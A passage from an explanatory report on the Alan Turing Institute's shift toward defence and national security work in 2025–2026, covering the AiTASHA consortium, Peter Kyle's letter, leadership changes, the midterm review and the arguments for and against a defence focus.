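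Existing tools mostly find patterns and display them. The AiTASHA team wants software that also represents the analyst's understanding of a situation, shows how uncertain it is and gives reasons the analyst could defend. They plan to build it by combining deep-learning models of text and images with graph-based statistical models that some of them developed earlier for national security. The work continues the 2022 theme of human-centred AI fairly directly.

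The Turing leads the consortium. The University of Warwick's *New research consortium will use AI to support national security analysts* names the statistician Jim Smith as Warwick's representative, and Cardiff University's *New research consortium will use AI to support and enhance intelligence analysis* names Jon Gillard as Cardiff's lead. Southampton is also a member. Cardiff lists Dundee as the remaining university, but the Turing's 2026 job advert lists Heriot-Watt instead, perhaps because a researcher moved.

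The Turing and Warwick say the grant was worth £1 million and came from EPSRC. In Dstl's *Partnering with the EPSRC funds vital defence research*, Richard Walters of the Turing says Dstl's partnership with EPSRC pays for defence work such as AI for intelligence analysis. He is almost certainly referring to AiTASHA.

Dstl and EPSRC also invest jointly in doctoral training, research hubs and computing, partly to supply defence with qualified staff. EPSRC's funding of AiTASHA is documented. Dstl probably contributes too, but the amount is unclear. A research council grant normally goes to the charity, so the £1 million is probably not part of Turing Innovations Limited's income.

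The Turing was still recruiting in July 2026 for a two-year post on the project, starting around the end of September, so it is too early to expect results.

### What reaches the armed forces

No output from the partnership is publicly known to be in military use. The published work consists mostly of papers, simulators and prototypes. Outsiders can check the methods and rerun the public code, but they can't see whether a partner adopted the results or which projects failed. The published projects may also be unrepresentative, since a partner is more likely to allow publication of general methods than of anything tied to a current operation.

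The advert for the radio team gives some idea of the unpublished work. The team's projects usually last one or two years, carry a high risk of failure, and produce proof-of-concept code and a technical report. Staff work on unclassified projects and on the partners' own systems, so a prototype could enter use without an announcement. Successful applicants go through a Dstl check on research workers, which suggests Dstl is closely involved in at least this team.

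Dstl publicises what it describes as a first-of-its-kind Army deployment of AI. It calls the deployment an early step towards command and control "at machine speed" and credits the MoD and industry partners with developing the software. On the same web page, it lists the Turing's study of chemical and biological contamination under academic achievements.

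## The push to put defence first, 2025 and 2026

At the start of 2025 defence was one of three "grand challenges" in the Turing's strategy, Turing 2.0, alongside health and the environment. The institute was already in difficulty, for reasons that had little to do with defence. Independent experts who reviewed it in 2024 saw clear value in its work but thought its governance was holding it back, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024). At the end of that year 93 staff signed a letter saying they lacked confidence in the leadership. BBC News' *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* reports that in April 2025 the chief scientist, Mark Girolami, planned to take forward only 22 of the institute's 104 projects.

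### Peter Kyle's letter

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wrote to the Turing's chair, Doug Gurr, in early July 2025. His department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), oversees UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the parent body of EPSRC, which pays the Turing's core grant. Kyle was not responsible for the MoD, GCHQ or MI5. In public, at least, the pressure to do more defence work came from the science side of government rather than the defence customers.

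Peter Kyle asked the institute to "prioritise its defence, national security and sovereign capabilities". "Sovereign" roughly means AI that the UK can build and run without depending on foreign suppliers. He also wanted senior managers with a suitable background. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* quotes his view that work outside defence "would need to be reoriented to support this renewed focus". He was asking for much more than a few extra defence projects, but his request was milder than the order to close most research programmes that UnHerd (2025) described.

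Kyle wrote that the Turing should keep the money it needed to carry out Turing 2.0. Further government investment would depend on "delivery of the vision" set out in his letter, and the government might review the longer-term arrangement in 2026. Employees alleged that he had threatened to withdraw funding, which fits what he wrote about future grants better than what he wrote about the current one.

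*Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence* (Villegas, 2025) quotes a further government promise to maintain the institute's defence and security research funding at its current level for three years, place more defence and security staff inside the institute, and supply new research problems. Defence and security income had been rising fast, so level funding offered less than the recent trend would have. Inflation would also reduce its real value unless the government raised the payments to match.

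Kyle also wanted the reforms to lead to "reduced dependency" on government funding from 2026-27, according to Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* (2025). This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the letter, because the MoD and the intelligence agencies are part of government. More work for them would make the Turing more dependent on government money unless defence companies or foreign governments paid for much of it.

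The letter fitted the government's wider defence policy. The Strategic Defence Review of 2025 had called greater use of autonomy and AI "an immediate priority" in changing the armed forces. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had also accepted a Nato target of spending 5% of national income on defence by 2035, of which up to 1.5% could go on related security investments. Asked whether money for the Turing would count towards the target, Downing Street said only that the 1.5% would include investments in the resilience of society, which could cover funding for the Turing.

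### The complaints, the reply and the resignation

By August the Turing had told about 50 of its more than 400 employees that they were at risk of redundancy. That month staff complained to the Charity Commission, accusing the leadership of misusing public funds, creating a toxic working environment and failing to deliver the charity's mission (Claridge, 2025, *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme*).

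The Turing answered that an independent investigation into an earlier complaint, made to UKRI, had found no concerns. UKRI's account, also reported by Civil Society, differs slightly. UKRI said it did not investigate directly, because the Turing is a separate legal entity, and passed the complaint to the institute's own whistleblowing team. That team may well have brought in an outside investigator, but an investigation the Turing was responsible for is only modest evidence in its favour.

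Gurr and the chief executive, Jean Innes, published their reply to Kyle on 15 August. Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025) quotes it at length. They agreed to "step up" the defence work, calling it a duty at a "time of national need", and to build closer relationships with the defence and security communities "at executive and board level". High-impact work on health and the environment would continue only where it could support the government's missions and the interests of private and philanthropic funders.

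Innes announced her resignation on 4 September, saying the institute's transformation was concluding and it was time for new leadership. An employee told Times Higher Education that her departure would not be enough, since some board members and executives had been in post for many years before she arrived (*UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*, 2025). Liz Kendall replaced Kyle as technology secretary in a reshuffle the same month.

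The policy continued after Kyle left his post. On 18 September Lord Vallance, a minister, answered a parliamentary question about the institute's progress against the terms of its £100 million grant. He wrote that the government was working with UKRI and the Turing to deliver Kyle's vision. He acknowledged some progress but gave no performance figures (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025).

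The Charity Commission had meanwhile opened a regulatory compliance case, according to Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025). Opening a case is not a finding of wrongdoing. In March 2026 the commission gave the charity regulatory advice, a milder step than a statutory inquiry. The staff had complained about management, money and culture, so the advice is unlikely to have settled whether a charity should put defence first.

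### The October 2025 programme

At the end of October 2025 the Turing announced a new research programme, having closed, spun out or completed 78 projects that did not fit its new direction. Girolami had planned to drop 82 of the 104 projects about three months before Kyle wrote the letter to which Computer Weekly attributes the change. So the letter probably had more influence on which projects survived than on how many.

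Defence benefited from the programme, which included the mission to protect critical national infrastructure, but health and the environment still had a place. Claridge's examples are "digital twins" of hearts for the NHS (computer models that mirror a real organ) and a system for more accurate weather forecasts. The Turing described its environmental forecasting as a "sovereign capability", according to Think Digital Partners' *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (2025). That phrase links the forecasting to the aims of Kyle's letter.

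A member of the House of Lords then asked what the government was doing to stop the new cyber-defence work from taking money from the Turing's other research. Baroness Lloyd replied on 12 November that defence was one of three grand challenges, and welcomed Gurr's commitment to "doubling down" on it. She gave no assurance about funding for the other two in her answer, which is also on Parallel Parliament.

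### Blythe Crawford's advice

The Turing's board also commissioned advice from Blythe Crawford, a retired RAF air commodore who had commanded the Air and Space Warfare Centre. He was to recommend by November how the institute could best support the government's plans for AI in defence, national security and intelligence. His recommendations do not appear to be public, so it is hard to tell how much they influenced later decisions.

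Crawford told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy on 17 November, in evidence on a different subject, that he had left the MoD the week before, after 34 years, and now worked for Tiberius Aerospace, a defence start-up (*Oral evidence*, 2025). He was apparently still at the ministry when the board commissioned him, and he joined a defence company around the time his advice was due. Neither fact is evidence of anything improper, but the board would have had good reason to ask how his past and future employers might benefit from a Turing that did more defence work.

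He didn't discuss the Turing in that session, but he said the UK had an advantage in testing autonomous systems in simulated battles, which is close to the war gaming already on the Defence AI Research Centre's agenda.

### The midterm review of April 2026

Gurr left in spring 2026 to chair the Competition and Markets Authority for five years. Within about a week, UKRI published the findings of an independent midterm review. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* reports strong foundations and clear evidence of scientific excellence, but the panel judged the institute's overall strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory".

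The panel's first recommendation was a "clear, single purpose mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core". The panel also asked for more transparent governance and priorities, board representation for key stakeholders, and a value-for-money framework agreed with EPSRC. It further recommended that the Turing reinstate external scientific advice and scrutiny. The word "reinstate" implies that the Turing had let this lapse, and outside scientists would have been useful to an institute choosing which projects to end.

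The panel went further than Kyle in one respect, because it wanted the Turing to have a single purpose, whereas he had asked for defence to come first among several activities. But "national resilience" is a broad term that could cover floods, power cuts and epidemics as well as hostile states. How much civilian research the Turing can keep depends largely on how broadly UKRI is willing to interpret the term.

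George Williamson, who became chief executive in May, has the kind of background Kyle had asked for. He was previously chief executive of HMGCC, the government's centre for national security engineering, which develops specialist tools at Hanslope Park in Milton Keynes. Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory'* reported his appointment alongside the review. UKRI gave him and the Turing until September to develop a plan with "critical success factors", which an independent assessor would then examine.

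On 30 November 2026, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* reported that reviewers had found "positive progress" and thought the institute was on the right trajectory. The article calls this a midterm review, the same name as the one in April, but its timing and attention to value for money make it most likely the follow-up that UKRI had promised. Value for money can improve and still fall short of satisfactory, the standard the institute missed in April.

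### One mission or several

The Turing's job advertisement *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, posted on 23 October 2026, suggests how the institute has interpreted the call for a single mission. It lists the institute's "key strategic mission areas" as environment, sustainability, defence and national security, and fundamental research in AI. On its face, this is more than one mission, and defence is not listed first.

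The rest of the advert makes the contradiction look smaller. The scientist's research agenda has to align with a set of "Transformative Resilience Goals", and the research is meant to improve resilience in practice, including in classified settings where necessary. The Turing seems to have made resilience the common purpose and kept environment and sustainability as part of it. UKRI's wording allows this, though it would surprise a reader who thought the panel meant a defence institute.

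Health is missing from the list, although it was one of the three grand challenges a year earlier. One advert is weak evidence, and health projects may continue under another heading or with outside money. If the omission reflects the new plan, health has lost more priority than the environment, perhaps because flood and storm forecasting is easier to present as national resilience than heart modelling.

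The post shows how the categories now overlap. It belongs to the fundamental research team, but the successful candidate will work across the whole portfolio, including defence, on language models that the UK can train and inspect for itself. The work includes fitting models onto "constrained" devices at the edge of a network, which would suit ships and vehicles as well as hospitals.

### The argument over a defence focus

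In arguing for the change, Kyle called the UK's AI capabilities "critical" to national security, and Vallance wanted the Turing to replace its broad portfolio with "a more focused model". DSIT thought it fair for government to have "some kind of input" because the institute relies heavily on public funds. Louis Mosley, the head of Palantir UK, told BBC News that the country was in an AI arms race and had to put all its resources into staying ahead. Palantir supplies data software to the British armed forces, so he has a commercial interest in military AI.

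The argument for focus is persuasive for an institute that had 104 projects, but it does not alone favour defence over health. The better reason to choose defence is that the Turing already has three research centres in the field, a decade of contact with the agencies, and staff who can work on the partners' own systems, all of which would be slow to replace. Choosing defence also meets Kyle's test that the institute should do research that companies and individual universities cannot or would not do.

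Employees objected that focusing on a single area was "too narrow" for a technology with so many uses. Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who co-chairs the parliamentary group on AI, told Times Higher Education that a defence focus was not "inherently problematic". But he thought ministers were using it as cover for the institute's wider failures, and that making defence almost the Turing's only work would be "a perversion" of its original mission. He also wanted the Turing to give the government dispassionate advice on ethics and regulation.

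His last point seems the most serious. After Innes resigned, the Turing's leaders allegedly told staff that ministers were not interested in work on digital society and policy. The institute still has policy researchers at CETaS, but CETaS is part of the defence programme. The agencies that fund that programme are among the bodies whose use of AI most needs independent scrutiny.

A narrow focus could even harm national security. Anthony Finkelstein, a former national security science adviser to the government, warned the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy that research funding might "overconcentrate" and lose a range of less obvious technologies that security depends on. Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist at Oxford, told the same session that health data was one of the assets that could give Britain an edge over other countries. Neither was talking about the Turing, but if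 they are right, an institute that drops health research to serve the national interest may be giving up one of the country's strengths.

Kyle's intervention also raised the question of who runs the charity. He acknowledged in his letter that the Turing was independent, and ministers and officials have continued to say so. By law the trustees must pursue the charity's objects, whatever a minister prefers. They can accept money with conditions attached if the work serves those objects, and nothing in the Turing's object of furthering education in the data sciences rules out defence research. Secret research is harder to reconcile with that object, because the public learns little from results it cannot read. In theory the trustees were free to refuse Kyle, but it is difficult to see how they could have done so, given how much the institute depends on the core grant.

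The Turing's work also carries some risk of duplication, mostly with other public bodies. DSIT's AI Security Institute works with Dstl to assess the "dual-use" scientific capabilities of advanced AI, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. According to DSIT's *Letter AI Security Institute*, it also works with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research, of which the Turing is a founding member. Kyle's test compares the Turing only with industry and universities, so it does not cover this overlap. The Turing's cyber-defence agents and radio sensing look distinct from the institute's testing of advanced models, but the Turing's work on AI security and its new interest in evaluating language models are closer to it.

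Some critics think reform is pointless. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, argued in July 2025 that the government should have the Turing "dismantled and rebuilt from the ground up", as UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from 'ground up', says think tank* (2025) reports. Others have called for it to be wound down. The defence work would still be needed either way, so Dstl and the other partners would have to find another host for the research centres, and could lose staff while they looked. The November 2026 finding makes closure less likely in the near term.

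### New money, a seat on the board and the MoD's own constraints

The clearest public commitment of defence money is still the one in Kyle's letter, which promised to maintain funding but not to raise it. That commitment is now less secure. Kyle left the post two months after making it, UKRI has reorganised its budgets, and Research Agenda's *UKRI, transformed* (2026) describes a "Burnham government" asserting its own views on research by November 2026. A new government might still honour its predecessor's commitment.

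The offer to embed more defence and security staff could matter more than the funding. Staff from Dstl or GCHQ who work alongside the researchers can explain what their organisations need and take prototypes back with them. They would also give those organisations day-to-day influence over the research without any change to the charity's constitution.

A formal seat for the MoD or Dstl would be a bigger step, because only the founding members nominate trustees. The midterm panel recommended representation for "key stakeholders", and the MoD is an obvious candidate, but UKRI does not name the stakeholders. The board could appoint someone with a defence background as an independent trustee. It had room for one in December 2025, when the Charity Commission listed nine trustees. A board with a nominee from each of the six founders and an equal number of independents would have at least twelve.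 Any such trustee would have a legal duty to the charity, not to the ministry.

The MoD has problems that more research at the Turing would not fix. The Strategic Defence Review gave AI a high priority, but in November 2025 Parliament's security committee was still waiting for the defence investment plan that would show what the ministry intended to fund. Wired-Gov's *Research and development (R&D) for UK defence*, from April 2026, describes a shortage of skilled recruits for posts that require advanced security clearance, and difficulty getting technology from prototype into use. The Turing competes for the same people and mostly produces prototypes.

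Crawford told the committee that the MoD designed its purchasing system around aircraft carriers, tanks and planes, and that bureaucracy had been the main obstacle when his team adapted weapons for Ukraine. The team still converted an air-to-air missile system to launch from the ground in ten weeks, when industry had expected more than a year. If he is right about the cause of the delays, a Turing devoted to defence could produce better prototypes without the armed forces getting them any sooner.
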